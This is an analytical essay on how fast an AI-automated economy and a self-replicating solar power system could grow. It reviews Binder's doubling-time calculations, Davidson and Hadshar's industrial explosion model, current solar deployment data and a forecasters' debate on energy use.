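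Labour wouldn't be free, because robots and computers cost money. Binder assumes a robot body costs $30,000 and that a robot working around the clock replaces about four full-time workers. If those workers earn $30 an hour, the robot pays for itself in six weeks. For the AI that controls it, he uses the same central estimate of the brain's computing power as Erdil and Besiroglu. On that estimate, a server that costs $425,000, including its share of the data centre, can replace 130 workers. Binder gives a payback time of about a week, although 130 workers at his figure of $70,000 a year would take about two and a half weeks to save that much. Either way the cost is small, and including it lowers the growth rate only from 0.61 to 0.56.

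Longer working hours raise the rate further. Many factories stand idle at night, when robots could run them. In official surveys, plant managers estimate how much they could produce in an emergency, with round-the-clock shifts and normal maintenance. Binder uses these estimates in one version of the calculation and assumes no downtime in another.

Construction delays slow growth. A half-built factory ties up steel and equipment that could be making more machines, and the faster the economy could otherwise grow, the more a given delay slows it. If each new machine in the two-industry economy waited six months before it started work, the growth rate would fall from 0.40 to about 0.33. Binder assumes average waits of six months for buildings and one month for equipment. Because builders add materials gradually, a six-month average wait corresponds to about a year of construction. Most factories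 now take one to two years to build, though Tesla built its Shanghai plant in 168 days.

The table gives the doubling time in months as Binder adds one assumption after another.

| Assumption added | Present hours | Emergency hours | No downtime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 14 | 10 | 6 |
| Robots and computing cost money | 15 | 11 | 7 |
| Mining needs twice as much equipment | 16 | 12 | 7 |
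| Construction delays | 18 | 14 | 9 |
| People consume part of the output | 36 | 26 | 15 |

Binder expects an automated economy to fall between the last two columns. The claim that output doubles "roughly every year" therefore assumes round-the-clock production and no consumption. In the last row, people reinvest 50% to 60% of output, a share that comes from a standard formula for how people trade consumption now for more later. For an economy that reinvests half its output, Binder gives a doubling time of 20 months, about the middle of the range.

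Longer delays matter less than the cost of replacing workers. If the materials in buildings waited two years on average, output would still double every 17 months at emergency hours, not counting costlier mining. Binder's August 2026 article claims that even a tenfold increase in the cost of robots and chips wouldn't affect growth significantly, but in his own series it lengthens the doubling time at emergency hours from 11 months to 18. The increase could also be more than tenfold, because the estimate of the brain's computing power has a plausible range of four orders of magnitude, and the true figure could be a hundred times higher. When a reader brought up computing costs, Binder conceded that a thousandfold increase could slow growth a lot, though he expected costs to fall quickly.

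Other countries show similar results. Binder repeated the free-labour calculation for 18 rich countries, using coarser tables. Excluding Ireland and Britain, whose data he distrusts, the doubling times range from one year in France to 1.8 years in Germany.

### Rearranging old methods

All of this assumes that robots work exactly as people did in 2017, in the same buildings and with the same machines. In the third part of the series, Binder asks what would change if firms redesigned production for cheap labour using only existing methods. They could stop building offices, canteens and driver's cabs. They could also build cheaper machines that wear out sooner, since a machine designed to last 30 years makes little sense in an economy that doubles every year.

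Some of the best methods would be old ones. A steel mill in 1947 employed far more people and far less machinery per tonne than a modern mill. Using so much labour was expensive when people did the work, but it would suit an economy where labour costs little and machinery limits growth. Because American industry has spent decades replacing workers with equipment, the rate at which it could grow if labour were free has more than halved since 1947. Binder combined recipes from five years between 1947 and 2017, using a computer to pick the best for each of 97 comparable products.

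With these changes, Binder's central estimate is a growth rate of 1 to 2 a year, or a doubling every four to eight months if everything is reinvested. This is much less certain than the one-year figure. He had the AI system Claude estimate how much cheaper each kind of equipment could become, and says no measurements support its answers. He also assumes regulatory delays disappear. He is most confident about the savings on offices and other things that only people need, which alone would bring the doubling time to about nine or ten months.

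### Minerals, oil and the switch to electricity

Rapid growth would force mining companies to work poorer deposits. Among the bulk metals, this matters most for copper. The average copper ore contained about 2% copper in 1900 and contains about 0.5% today. If the world economy were ten times as large, miners would be working ore of about 0.15%, and each tonne of copper would need 3.3 times as much equipment as today. Below roughly 0.1%, the copper is dispersed through ordinary rock instead of forming separate mineral grains, and extracting it takes 100 to 1,000 times as much energy.

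Iron and aluminium are much more plentiful, and aluminium can replace copper in most electrical uses. Binder calculates that higher metal prices would lower the growth rate by only about 0.02 a year over the first several doublings. But his estimates for individual metals stop once the economy has grown tenfold, which would take less than four years at one doubling every 14 months. He expects new technology to have changed production by then, which may be right, but the calculation was supposed to work without new technology.

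Oil would run short first. Doubling the world's stock of buildings and machines would take 700 to 1,000 billion barrels, and about 1,500 billion remain. Building an economy five times as large with today's methods would take more oil than is left. A reader pointed out that companies already make oil from coal and natural gas, and Binder agreed that there are plenty of substitutes. Coal could last for many doublings, but he thinks burning that much of it would be catastrophic for the climate.

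An economy that gave up fossil fuels would grow more slowly. If solar panels with four hours of battery storage supplied all the power at the costs projected for 2030, the growth rate at emergency hours, before accounting for construction delays, would fall from 0.79 to 0.45. Output would double every 18 months instead of every 11. At 2023 costs, doubling would take 22 months. Nuclear power would do slightly better than solar at 2030 costs, doubling output every 17 months.

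This makes the lower rows of Binder's table look too optimistic. He doubles the equipment needed for mining to cover both poorer ores and the replacement of fossil fuels, but that lowers the growth rate only to 0.70, well above 0.45. A reader also objected that four hours of storage is far too little for a reliable solar grid, and Binder agreed. Even with full reinvestment, a solar-powered economy would probably take closer to two years than one to double its output.

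### Getting there from today's economy

The United States makes too many consumer goods and too few machines to start growing at this pace. The two-industry economy would have the same problem if 70 of its 100 machines made clothes and had to keep doing so. The other 30 would build 15 new machines a year while 10 of the 100 wore out, so growth would start at only 5% a year. All of the added machines would build more machines, and as their share of the economy rose, the growth rate would approach 40%. The economy would take 5.5 years to double the first time and 2.6 years the second.

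The second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* works this out for 71 groups of American industries. Binder keeps consumption at today's level and has a computer find the best investment plan. Machinery and metal production double within months because they start small. Utilities, mainly electricity, are the slowest of the important industries because they are already large and need a lot of capital to expand. Binder uses utilities as his measure of the whole economy because every other industry needs energy.

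With emergency hours and no delays, utility output doubles in 2.4 years. Binder considers four to five years more likely, because construction would cause delays and people would consume some of the output. If people save half of output and new capital takes half a year to start work, the first doubling takes 4.3 years and the second takes another 2.3 years. If they save 30% and the delay is one year, the first doubling takes nearly seven years. Scrapping houses and shops for parts would help very little.

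Doubling in four years means growth of 19% a year, not far above the 15% that China reached in its fastest years. The second doubling, at around 40% a year, has no precedent in a large economy. The model has over 20 million robots by then and hundreds of millions by the eighth year.

Unlike real investors, Binder's planner knows from the first day which investments will pay off and has robots that already work. Binder acknowledges that investors might hesitate and that the first automated building sites would be slow. On the other hand, firms may have shifted towards robots and machine-building before AI can do everything. Binder also expects the boom to raise the prices of physical goods at first, because investors would outbid one another for machinery and builders. More people might work in factories for a while.

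### Three stages of an industrial explosion

Tom Davidson, who wrote the Open Philanthropy report on explosive growth, arrived at a similar doubling time with Hadshar in *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), which divides the process into three stages.

In the first stage, AI directs human workers. They wear cameras and microphones so that the AI can watch what they do and tell them how to do it better. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that this would make workers about twice as productive and that better-run firms would triple output. Former office workers would double the number of people in manual jobs. Multiplying these gives a factor of 12, which they round to ten.

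They think this tenfold gain could come within a few years. But people who work better still need steel, electricity and machines, and Binder's planner needs over six years to quadruple energy output even with as many robots as it can use. The factor of three for better management also looks high. In the third part of his series, Binder cites official data showing that a factory more productive than 90% of its competitors makes about 50% more than the average one from the same inputs. He thinks AI could close only about a third of that gap.

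The second stage is fully autonomous factories. American manufacturers produced $2.6 trillion of value in 2022 with $5.4 trillion of physical capital (Davidson and Hadshar write "bn", apparently by mistake), so they would take about two years to produce value equal to their capital. Round-the-clock operation and better management by AI would cut that to a year or less. This estimate doesn't independently confirm Binder's, because Davidson and Hadshar thank him and a colleague for suggesting the approach.

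Their second method starts with a humanoid robot that costs $100,000 and does $240,000 worth of work a year, so it would pay for itself in five months. They lengthen this to between one and two years because new factories cost more than rented ones and rushed construction is expensive. They then shorten it to about a year because AI would replace the engineers and managers whose work is now part of a robot's cost. They give this method less weight, and the corrections are larger than the original estimate. For comparison, the world's stock of robots most recently took six years to double.

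The third stage is nanotechnology, in which microscopic machines copy themselves in days or weeks. Small things generally reproduce faster than large ones. An engineer who read Binder's series calculated that a self-copying machine shop would double in about a year at normal size, and in about five weeks if it ran day and night and everything in it were a fifth as large. But many processes don't speed up at smaller scales, and he gave ovens and electric motors as examples.

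### How the doubling could speed up

Davidson and Hadshar get from a doubling time of a year to one of a few days by using experience curves, which describe how the cost of a product falls as an industry makes more of it. If robots cost half as much to make, they argue, the same effort produces twice as many, and the robot population grows twice as fast. How quickly growth accelerates therefore depends on how many times production has to double before costs halve.

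The studies Davidson and Hadshar cite give very different estimates. It takes one to ten doublings in the chemical industry, three for the economy as a whole, and only 0.2 for computer chips. An investment firm estimates one for robots but gives no raw data. Davidson and Hadshar settle on one to five.

Suppose the time it takes the number of robots to double halves after every three doublings. If the first three doublings take a year each, the next three take six months each, the three after that take three months each, and so on. All the doublings, however many there are, fit into six years. The doubling time falls below a week after 18 doublings, when there are about 260,000 times as many robots as at the start.

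The weak step is the assumption that halving the cost doubles the growth rate. It holds while construction delays are short compared with the doubling time, but Binder shows that it fails once the two become similar. In his simplest model,

g × e^(g × delay) = k

where k is the growth rate without any delay. If k is 0.8 and the delay is three months, g is 0.68. Making capital sixteen times as productive raises k to 12.8 but g only to about 4.3, roughly six times as fast instead of sixteen. Output then doubles every two months, whereas Davidson and Hadshar's rule would give about three weeks. Very short doubling times thus require much faster construction as well as cheaper machines. Experience curves also come from industries whose costs fell partly because of research elsewhere, so an industry that grew a thousandfold in a few years might not move along the same curve.

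Davidson and Hadshar base their estimate of the final speed on how fast animal populations double. Fruit fly populations can double in days under ideal conditions, and rat populations in about six weeks. Bacteria double even faster, but Davidson and Hadshar exclude them as too simple. They chose animals with brains because the machines must also be able to build the rest of a modern economy.

The flies show that complicated, self-copying things with brains can double in number in days. But a fly in a laboratory eats food that plants and people have made, and it produces only more flies. It doesn't mine ore or refine silicon. A robot economy would have to do all of that, and its slowest essential process would limit the rest. So we can infer very little from flies about how fast an industry could replicate.

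### Automation, chips and demand

Binder's calculation assumes that machines can already do the work, but in August 2026 he wrote that current AI systems were not close to AGI and that his attempts to automate his own job had failed. Robots can fold laundry and assemble cardboard boxes, and he expects AGI to solve the remaining problems in robotics. Factories could also give robots simpler tasks than they gave people.

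The growth rate depends mainly on mining, manufacturing, construction and power, so this scenario doesn't require machines to do every job, such as babysitting. But it does require both AGI and cheap, durable robots, which are separate achievements. Even if AGI arrived tomorrow, the rapid growth would be delayed until the robots were ready.

The tables can also hide bottlenecks, because each industry is an average of many products. One reader of the series suspected advanced computer chips would be the limit, because chip plants are extremely complex and slow to build. Binder replied that chips are a small share of the capital the economy needs, even under pessimistic cost assumptions, and that producers could start more plants to make up for long construction times. The reader wasn't convinced that money could buy such rapid expansion. Binder remained sceptical of the objection, but said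 he hadn't investigated it in detail and that the bottleneck might be hidden within a larger industry.

Trade raises a similar problem. Binder treats the economy as closed, which in effect assumes that the United States could use American methods to make everything it now imports. Dysprosium, for example, a metal used in heat-resistant magnets, comes mostly from southern China and Myanmar. Obtaining enough of it for five to ten times as many magnets would mean mining 50 to 100 times its weight in other rare earths. Motors can be made without it, but they perform worse. This doesn't prove that a bottleneck would stop growth, but a model with 398 industries can't rule one out.

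Another reader asked who would want so many goods: "who is buying a car every other day?" Others answered that governments might engage in arms races or try to remake the world, and that neither has a natural limit. The questioner replied that these were special scenarios, not ordinary economic growth. The objection has some force, because Binder estimates that everyone could have a wealthy American's living standard after only three or four doublings. If output keeps doubling every year or two, more of it will soon have to go to something other than ordinary consumption, such as weapons, computing or industry in space.

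### Whether countries could choose not to grow

Governments could forbid or slow automated industry. Binder expects regulation to delay it but doubts that anyone could prevent it for long. If one American state bans the robots, investors will go to another. If the United States bans them and China doesn't, China will soon have a far larger industry. If both agree to stop, they must also stop every other country that could import or develop the technology, and each country will always have an incentive to break the agreement.

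Military power makes the pressure stronger. With output doubling every year, a country with a two-year head start produces four times as much as its rival. How much a country consumes also affects its security. If two equal countries could both grow at 0.80 a year but one consumed half its output, it would have less than half the other's production after two years.

The argument is strong against a ban by one country acting alone, but weaker against an agreement among the largest powers, partly because of Binder's own results. An industrial explosion needs power stations, mines and factories, which are hard to hide, and its first doubling takes years. A country with 1% of the world's industry would need 6.6 doublings to match what the rest of the world has now. During that time the others could cut off its chips, threaten it, or abandon the ban and use their far larger industries to overtake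 it. Knowing this, a small country might decide not to try.

Citizens might also want limits for their own protection. Binder warns that rulers of an automated economy wouldn't need their people as taxpayers or soldiers, and could ignore them as the rulers of some oil states do. His only reason for thinking this prospect wouldn't produce lasting political opposition is that less cautious countries would pull ahead. Competition gives governments a strong reason to allow automated industry, but they might still restrict it.

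### A possible growth rate and a likely one

Vasco Grilo shared Moorhouse's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), a podcast interview with Binder, on an online forum and commented that Binder's analyses show that an industrial explosion is possible but provide very little information about how likely it is. This seems right, since Binder gives no probability that AGI arrives by a certain date, that robots become cheap enough, or that governments allow them to multiply. His series describes what would be physically feasible if all of these happened.

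He goes further and argues that if full automation would make the economy double every year or two, economists who forecast slow growth are implicitly forecasting that full automation won't happen, and should defend that as a claim about technology. But they could expect full automation and still forecast slow growth. They may doubt that owners would reinvest most of the output, or expect physical production to grow rapidly while GDP does not, because GDP gives little weight to very cheap goods.

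East Asia provides a rough test of how close real economies come to the theoretical maximum when workers are plentiful. Some countries there reinvested about 40% of their output while millions of people left farms for factories. Multiplying Binder's free-labour rate of 0.61 by that share gives growth of about 0.24 a year. Actual growth was around 8 to 10% a year over decades, and about 15% in China's best years. Part of the gap arose because farmers had to learn new trades and much of the investment went into housing, which doesn't produce more capital. If automated economies fell short by the same factor of two or so, output would double every two or three years instead of every year or so.

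## Solar power that could rebuild itself in weeks

Binder estimated that a switch to solar power would lengthen an automated economy's doubling time from 11 months to 18, assuming existing production methods. In the fourth part of his series, he drops that assumption and estimates that a solar power system could reproduce itself in about two weeks if engineers designed it for speed and robots did all the work.

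### Energy payback time

The energy payback time of a power system is the time it needs to produce as much energy as it took to build. If making and installing a solar panel takes 600 kilowatt-hours, counting every step from mining onwards, and the panel generates 2 kilowatt-hours a day, its energy payback time is 300 days.

Three hundred of these panels could power the production of one new panel a day. If all their electricity went into making panels, their number would at first grow by 1/300 a day. It would double in 208 days, because the new panels would help to make others. In general,

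maximum growth rate = 1 / energy payback time

shortest doubling time = 0.69 × energy payback time

where 0.69 is ln 2. Everything an economy makes takes energy, so an economy that relies on these panels can't keep growing faster than this, even if labour and machines are free. Greater efficiency would let it exceed the limit for a while, but not for many doublings. Any electricity that goes to something other than expansion keeps growth below the limit.

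Published payback times for the same panel can differ by a factor of two or more. Many studies credit the panel with the fuel that a power station would have burned to generate the same electricity. Binder counts only the electricity, which gives a longer payback time and is the right measure for an economy that runs on solar power.

### Energy as the tightest sector

Other products have payback times too. For steel, it is how long steelworks take to make enough steel to replace what is in them and in the machines and power stations that supply them. Binder calculated these times from the 2017 American tables. He assumed that robots do the work, factories run at emergency hours, and nobody builds offices or canteens.

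| Sector | Payback time, present energy mix | Payback time, solar electricity only |
|---|---|---|
| Oil and gas extraction | 41 days | 4 days |
| Electricity generation | 30 days | 1.6 years |
| Machine tools | 29 days | 29 days |
| Iron and steel | 18 days | 19 days |
| **Maximum growth rate of the whole economy** | **1.15 a year** | **0.48 a year** |

In both columns, energy limits growth more than any other sector. In the solar economy, electricity alone limits growth to 0.64 a year, not far above the 0.48 that the whole economy could reach.

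With the present energy mix, energy limits growth much less. Making it free would raise the maximum growth rate only from 1.15 to about 1.5 a year, cutting the doubling time from seven months to five and a half. Machine tools and steel would then hold growth back. No sector in the middle column has a payback time above six weeks, but the economy takes months to double because each sector needs the products of all the others as well as its own.

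Free energy would help a solar economy far more than a fossil-fuelled one. Without energy costs, the solar economy would be nearly the same as the fossil-fuelled one, so its maximum growth rate should roughly triple, to about 1.5 a year. But however fast solar panels reproduce, the whole economy can't double in less than about five and a half months unless the rest of industry also improves on these methods.

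### The least energy a material can take

Engineers can shorten the payback time by using less material or by using less energy to produce each kilogram. Thermodynamics limits the second approach. Separating iron from the oxygen in its ore takes at least about 7 megajoules per kilogram of iron (a megajoule is 0.28 kilowatt-hours), and steelmaking now takes about 13. Aluminium takes 76 megajoules per kilogram, against a minimum of 29, and polyethylene takes 28, against a minimum of 17.5.

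These numbers overstate the gap, because the figures for present use count the fuel burned to generate electricity rather than the electricity itself. The best iron and aluminium plants use at most about twice the minimum energy, and decades of engineering have barely changed that ratio.

The theoretical minimum energy needed to produce copper is below zero, because most copper ore contains sulphur, which releases more energy when it reacts with oxygen than separating the copper requires. But in practice a kilogram takes 37 megajoules, because miners have to process about 200 tonnes of rock for each tonne of copper. Most of the savings in Binder's design therefore come from using less material.

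### A plastic film that lasts a year

Today's solar panels are built to last about 25 years, and most of their mass is there to make them durable. A long life adds little when the fleet doubles every few weeks, so Binder designs every component to last one year. He chose solar over nuclear power because reactors are large and slow to build, and over fossil fuels because those fuels are finite and emit carbon dioxide.

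His panel resembles the plastic sheeting that farmers spread over soil. Robots unroll it and fix it to the ground with steel staples. It weighs 100 grams per square metre, including the staples. Two layers of perovskite, a family of crystals that absorb light very strongly, generate the electricity. Each is half a thousandth of a millimetre thick. The upper layer absorbs visible light and the lower one absorbs near-infrared. The perovskite layers account for only 7% of the energy needed to make the film, while the plastic sheets around them account for nearly half.

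A sunny site receives an average of 200 watts per square metre over day and night. Binder assumes that the film converts 25% of this in standard tests and loses a fifth of the result to dust, heat and wiring, which leaves 40 watts. Making a square metre of the film alone takes 4.1 megajoules, and the film generates that much energy in 28 hours.

The rest of the system takes much more. Copper cables collect the current and converters raise its voltage, because a high-voltage line needs far less metal to carry the same power. Aluminium lines then carry it 1,000 kilometres to the factories, and batteries supply power at night. The payback time of the whole system is 10.4 days:

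- 1.8 days for the film, including extra film to make up for losses in the batteries and lines
- 6.6 days for cables, converters and transmission lines
- 2.0 days for batteries

Transmission distance therefore affects the payback time more than the panel does. If the factories stood beside the solar field, the payback time would fall to 4.3 days, and with 3,000 kilometres of transmission it would rise to 28 days.

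The batteries store energy by turning iron ore into iron, and release it by letting the iron rust. They return only about 55% of the electricity that goes in. Lithium-ion batteries return 85 to 90%, but need about ten times as much material for the same storage. Binder's figures imply roughly twelve hours of average output in storage, enough for a night but not for a week of cloud. Three days of storage would add about ten days to the payback time, doubling it. Factories could instead shut down in bad weather, but that would also slow growth.

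### From a ten-day payback to a sixteen-day doubling

With a payback time of 10.4 days, the system could double in 7.2 days if it could use its energy immediately and needed no factories. Binder corrects for both assumptions.

Much of the energy goes into materials before the system generates anything. Refining copper takes a week, for example, and a field that robots finish at sunset produces nothing until morning. On average, the energy goes in 2.4 days before the power comes out. This lowers growth in the same way as the construction delays in Binder's earlier model. If g is the growth rate per day,

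g × payback time × e^(g × delay) = 1

With a delay of 2.4 days, the doubling time rises to 8.7 days.

The energy needed to build the factories makes a bigger difference. An aluminium smelting cell, for example, takes 2.6 million megajoules to build. Making a year's worth of aluminium in it takes 62 million, so after about 16 days the aluminium has taken as much energy to make as the cell took to build. In an ordinary economy the cell would run for years, and the energy used to build it would hardly matter. But in an economy growing at rate g, the average age of equipment is 1/g, which is ten days if growth is 10% a day. A cell that age has made little aluminium, and all the energy used to build the cell has to be counted against that small amount.

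Binder made similar estimates for all 36 processes needed to build the system. Added together, they give

payback time = 10.4 + 154 × g

in days. Faster growth means younger factories, which lengthen the payback time and so slow growth. The two effects balance when g is 0.054 a day. The payback time is then 18.7 days, and output doubles every 13 days. Adding the time it takes to build the factories, mostly two to three weeks each, brings the doubling time to 16 days.

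| Included in the calculation | Shortest doubling time |
|---|---|
| Energy to make the system | 7.2 days |
| The same, with supply delays | 8.7 days |
| Energy to make the system and its factories | 13 days |
| The same, with supply and construction delays | 16 days |

Binder's other designs, which leave out the batteries, the long lines or both, double in 9 to 23 days.

### How much the delays and factories matter

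The 16-day figure excludes transport between factories. Even if every link in the supply chain added as much as twelve days, Binder's designs would double in ten days to a month.

Construction today is far slower than that. Combining the two formulas gives a rough estimate for longer delays:

g × (10.4 + 154 × g) × e^(g × delay) = 1

An average delay of six or seven days reproduces Binder's 16-day result. The doubling time rises to 41 days with a three-month delay and 100 days with a one-year delay. Doubling in weeks therefore depends on very fast construction as well as thin panels, though 100 days would still be extraordinarily fast.

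The factories are a weaker part of the calculation. Binder had Claude work out the lightest plant that could perform each process for a year. Relative to what they process, most of these plants tie up between one-sixth and all of the energy that comparable industries tie up today. Trucks are the exception, at about a nineteenth, because they run day and night. When Binder used the capital of today's industries instead, the doubling time before delays rose from 13 days to 32.

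Davidson and Hadshar expect microscopic machines eventually to double in days. Binder's calculation suggests that they could double that fast only if they used power where they generated it. A nanotechnological economy that stored electricity overnight and sent it across a continent would still need batteries and wires, which would keep its doubling time in the range of weeks.

### Minerals and land

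A few rare elements would run short before land did. The table compares the amounts Binder's system needs with known reserves, the deposits that companies can mine profitably today. The last column is calculated from his figures.

| Element | Needed for 100 TW (million tonnes) | Known reserves (million tonnes) | Power at which reserves run out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caesium | 0.31 | at most 0.19 | 60 TW |
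| Iodine | 9.1 | 6.3 | 70 TW |
| Tin | 1.2 | 6.0 | 480 TW |
| Nickel | 26 | 140 | 540 TW |
| Copper | 88 | 980 | 1,100 TW |
| Iron | 2,751 | 87,000 | 3,200 TW |

Binder rounds the limit to about 100 TW for iodine and caesium, five times the world's present energy use, and to about 1,000 TW for tin. These aren't absolute limits. Seawater contains plenty of iodine, though extracting it would cost more, and only the perovskite needs caesium, so other designs could probably do without it.

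He is too optimistic about copper. He writes that it would limit expansion only once panels covered most of the land, at close to 6,000 TW. But by his own figures, reserves would run out at 1,100 TW, and all known resources, including deposits not yet worth mining, at about 1,700 TW. Aluminium could replace much of the copper, though that would change the design.

Short-lived panels also have to be recycled. The table shows the material the system contains at one time, but the panels wear out after a year. Without recycling, even a fleet that had stopped growing would need new supplies of all the iodine and caesium in its panels every year.

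If panels covered all the world's land, they would generate about 6,000 TW, assuming every square metre were as sunny as Binder's site. After losses in batteries and long transmission lines, users would get about 4,000 TW. This is a physical upper limit that leaves no room for farms, forests or cities, and waste heat would become a problem well before output reached that level.

The 16-day pace could not last long in any case. Solar panels now generate an average of 0.32 TW. If that output doubled every 16 days, the panels would use up the known caesium reserves in four months and cover all of Earth's land in less than eight. The doubling from 50 to 100 TW would take up 1.9 million square kilometres, almost the area of Mexico, in 16 days. Even if robots could lay film that fast, governments and landowners seem very unlikely to agree to it.

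### Unproven parts and longer supply chains

Perovskite cells of this type have reached 28% efficiency in the laboratory, but nobody makes them on the scale the design requires. Their efficiency isn't critical, because halving it would only raise the film's contribution to the payback time from 1.8 days to 3.6.

The panels' durability matters little while the fleet is doubling every 16 days, because only about 7% of them would be more than two months old. If every panel failed at that age, the loss would be small at first but a serious burden once growth slowed. The battery catalyst also has to last a year, but researchers have tested it for only hundreds of hours. With a simpler catalyst, the batteries would return 50% of the electricity put into them instead of 55%.

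The larger risk is that no cheap thin film works at all. Today's silicon panels take about a year to generate the energy used to make them, so relying on them would mean a doubling time of at least eight months. Manufacturers could make silicon panels lighter if they gave up some durability, but Binder doesn't estimate how much that would help.

Robots and computer chips might also limit growth more than energy does. They need longer supply chains than steel or plastic, and Binder concedes that he can't work out their limits from basic physics in the same way. Even the simple silicon switches in his converters come from plants that must run for 151 days before they have processed as much energy as it took to build them. His calculation shows only that energy need not prevent an economy from doubling in weeks.

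### How fast solar power is growing now

Solar capacity is growing quickly, but about sixty times more slowly than in Binder's design. The International Renewable Energy Agency's *Renewable energy highlights* (2026) puts world capacity at 2,397 gigawatts (GW) at the end of 2025, 514 GW more than a year earlier. At that growth rate of 27%, capacity doubles every 2.9 years.

*Snapshot of Global PV Markets 2026* (2026), from the international solar research programme IEA PVPS, puts global solar capacity at 2,973 GW, up from 2,276 GW a year earlier. At that rate, capacity doubles every 2.6 years. Published totals differ partly because some countries report the power their panels can produce, while others report the smaller amount their equipment can feed into the grid. IEA PVPS converts the lower figures to panel capacity and adds installations that it thinks official statistics miss.

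Capacity is the maximum output in strong sunlight, so it overstates solar power's share of world energy. Solarserver's *Globaler Photovoltaik-Ausbau im Jahr 2025 bei 664 Gigawatt* (2026), a German summary of an industry outlook by SolarPower Europe, reports that solar power generated 2,778 TWh in 2025. That is an average of 0.32 TW, about a tenth of the roughly 3 TW of capacity and less than 2% of the world's energy supply. Raising average output to 20 TW would take six doublings, which would take 17 years at the pace IRENA reports or just over three months at Binder's pace.

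Growth is already slowing. According to PV Tech, a trade publication, yearly installations rose by 85% in 2023, 32% in 2024 and only 12% in 2025. In June 2026, SolarPower Europe expected them to fall by 8% that year. In November, the Norwegian news article *Kina-brems gir fall i ny solkraft* (Øvrebø, 2026) reported that the IEA expected a larger fall of 14%, from 634 to 547 GW, which would be the first in more than a decade. The research firm BloombergNEF expected 556 GW, down from its August forecast of 649 GW.

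China is the main reason. It installed more than half of the world's new capacity in 2025, but a reform that year made solar and wind producers sell their power on the open market, where prices are much lower. BloombergNEF expected Chinese installations to fall by 37% in 2026.

The IEA expects the world to install 632 GW of solar in 2030, almost the same as in 2025. If yearly additions stay flat, capacity grows linearly and each doubling takes longer than the last. SolarPower Europe forecasts 864 GW of additions in 2030 and a total capacity of 6.6 TW, but even that implies a doubling time of more than four years.

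Solar developers increasingly struggle with permits, crowded grids and hours when there is so much solar power that its price falls below zero. Neither energy payback nor manufacturing capacity limits solar power today. With a payback time of about a year, the growth that IRENA reports uses energy equal to roughly a quarter of all solar output. According to IEA PVPS, manufacturers could make about 1 TW of panels a year, far more than customers install, and prices in China have fallen by more than 60% since early 2023.

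AI could help with some of this, such as by planning grids and building storage. But a solar industry that doubled every few weeks would also need demand for electricity to grow just as fast. In Binder's scenario, that demand comes from automated factories, which use the power to build more panels and factories.

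## A thousandfold rise in energy use and the heat limit on Earth

A thousandfold rise would take world energy use from 20 TW to 20,000 TW, about 12% of the sunlight that reaches the Earth. If all that energy were used on Earth, the heat alone could make much of the planet unliveable. Forecasters who have studied AI for years disagree by more than a century about when energy use will rise this much.

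### Two dates from three forecasters

*AI Timelines* (Habryka, 2023) is a three-hour written debate between Daniel Kokotajlo, then at the AI company OpenAI, Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy and Ege Erdil of Epoch AI. Each gave a probability distribution for when AI would be able to replace 99% of the jobs people then did entirely remotely, and another for when "humanity or its descendants" would use 1,000 times as much energy as humanity did at the time. The table gives their medians.

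| Forecaster | AI can do 99% of remote jobs | Energy use rises a thousandfold | Years between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | 2027 (4 years away) | 2031 | 4 |
| Cotra | 2036 (13 years away) | before 2177 | – |
| Erdil | 2063 (40 years away) | 2177 | 114 |

Habryka's chart marks Cotra's median for energy with a dotted line but gives no year. Her median must be earlier than Erdil's, which was too late to fit on the chart.

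Kokotajlo's and Erdil's median dates were 36 years apart for the jobs milestone and 146 years apart for the thousandfold rise in energy use. By that measure, they disagreed much more about what would follow AGI than about when it would arrive.

But the 114 years in Erdil's row don't necessarily mean that he expected an automated economy to grow slowly. He also gave a one-in-five chance that AI would take more than 175 years to be able to do the jobs. That implies a chance of just under 80% that it could do them by 2177, compared with 50% for the thousandfold rise by then. He could have thought that the rise would always come about a century after automation, or that it had a 60% chance of coming soon after automation and would otherwise come much later or never.

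His writing elsewhere fits the second reading better. In the debate, he put the chance that regulation and similar obstacles would keep AI from speeding up economic growth at least tenfold well under 50%. Metacast's listing for a later podcast, *AGI is Still 30 Years Away*, describes him and Tamay Besiroglu as convinced that the economy will eventually double every year or two. At that pace, ten doublings would take 10 to 20 years.

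Even Erdil's date of 2177 for a thousandfold rise requires energy use to grow by an average of 4.6% a year, about twice the rate of the past 60 years. At the historical rate, it would happen in the 2340s.

### The reasons they gave

Kokotajlo and Cotra started from the same kind of model, which estimates how much computing power it takes to train an AI that can do most work, and when companies will have that much. Kokotajlo thought the best AI of 2023 was only a few years from doing the job of an OpenAI engineer. Cotra expected it to take longer, because AI was poor at learning unfamiliar skills and tended to fail on unusual inputs. She gave a 25% chance to Kokotajlo's scenario or a faster one, and a 15% chance to Erdil's or a slower one.

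Erdil gave a 50% chance that a model of this kind captured most of what mattered, in which case he would roughly agree with Cotra about the jobs. If it didn't, he saw no other clear path to AGI and expected much longer timescales.

His reason on energy was more general, a "skepticism of arguments that imply wild conclusions". He wrote that one can tell equally convincing stories for and against a thousandfold rise within 20 years, and he found it hard to judge how much either should count. Kokotajlo called this a poor guide to the truth compared with building models and debating them. They then agreed to discuss the jobs instead, so they barely debated energy, the question on which they differed most.

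Erdil's scepticism is a good reason to give a wide range of dates, but it doesn't favour 2177 over 2100 or 2400. When Kokotajlo asked why the jobs would take another 30 years after 2030 and not 3 or 300, Erdil answered that he was relying on intuition to give the betting odds he would accept.

Kokotajlo explained his date in the comments below the debate. He expected AGI around 2027, superintelligent AI within a year of that, and an economy of self-replicating robots within about three more years. He expected the thousandfold rise then or shortly afterwards.

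This is faster than anything Binder calculated for a whole economy. Even if the robots had started multiplying at the beginning of 2028, ten doublings in three years would mean one every 3.6 months. The fast end of Binder's range is four months, which assumes redesigned factories and leaves out the slow start from today's economy. Kokotajlo's date therefore depends on superintelligent AI inventing much better industrial technology almost at once and building it with hardly any delay.

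One reader gave the thousandfold rise less than a 0.1% chance of happening within 10 to 20 years. By his figures, world energy use has never doubled in less than about 18 years, and a large power station takes five to ten years to build. Another reader replied that these figures describe an industry run by people, and that superintelligent AI could plausibly build fusion plants on a large scale, or even a Dyson sphere, within five years of AGI. The historical record can't settle the disagreement, because labour was always scarce. But the reply is no stronger, because the second reader didn't work out how long these technologies would take to build.

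### A bet and some later revisions

In the comments, another reader responded to the disagreement by offering to bet €10,000 on whether energy use in 2027 would be more than 31.6 times its 2023 level. Energy use would reach that level in 2027 if it rose a thousandfold between 2023 and 2031 at a constant percentage rate, because 2027 is the halfway point and 31.6 is the square root of 1,000.

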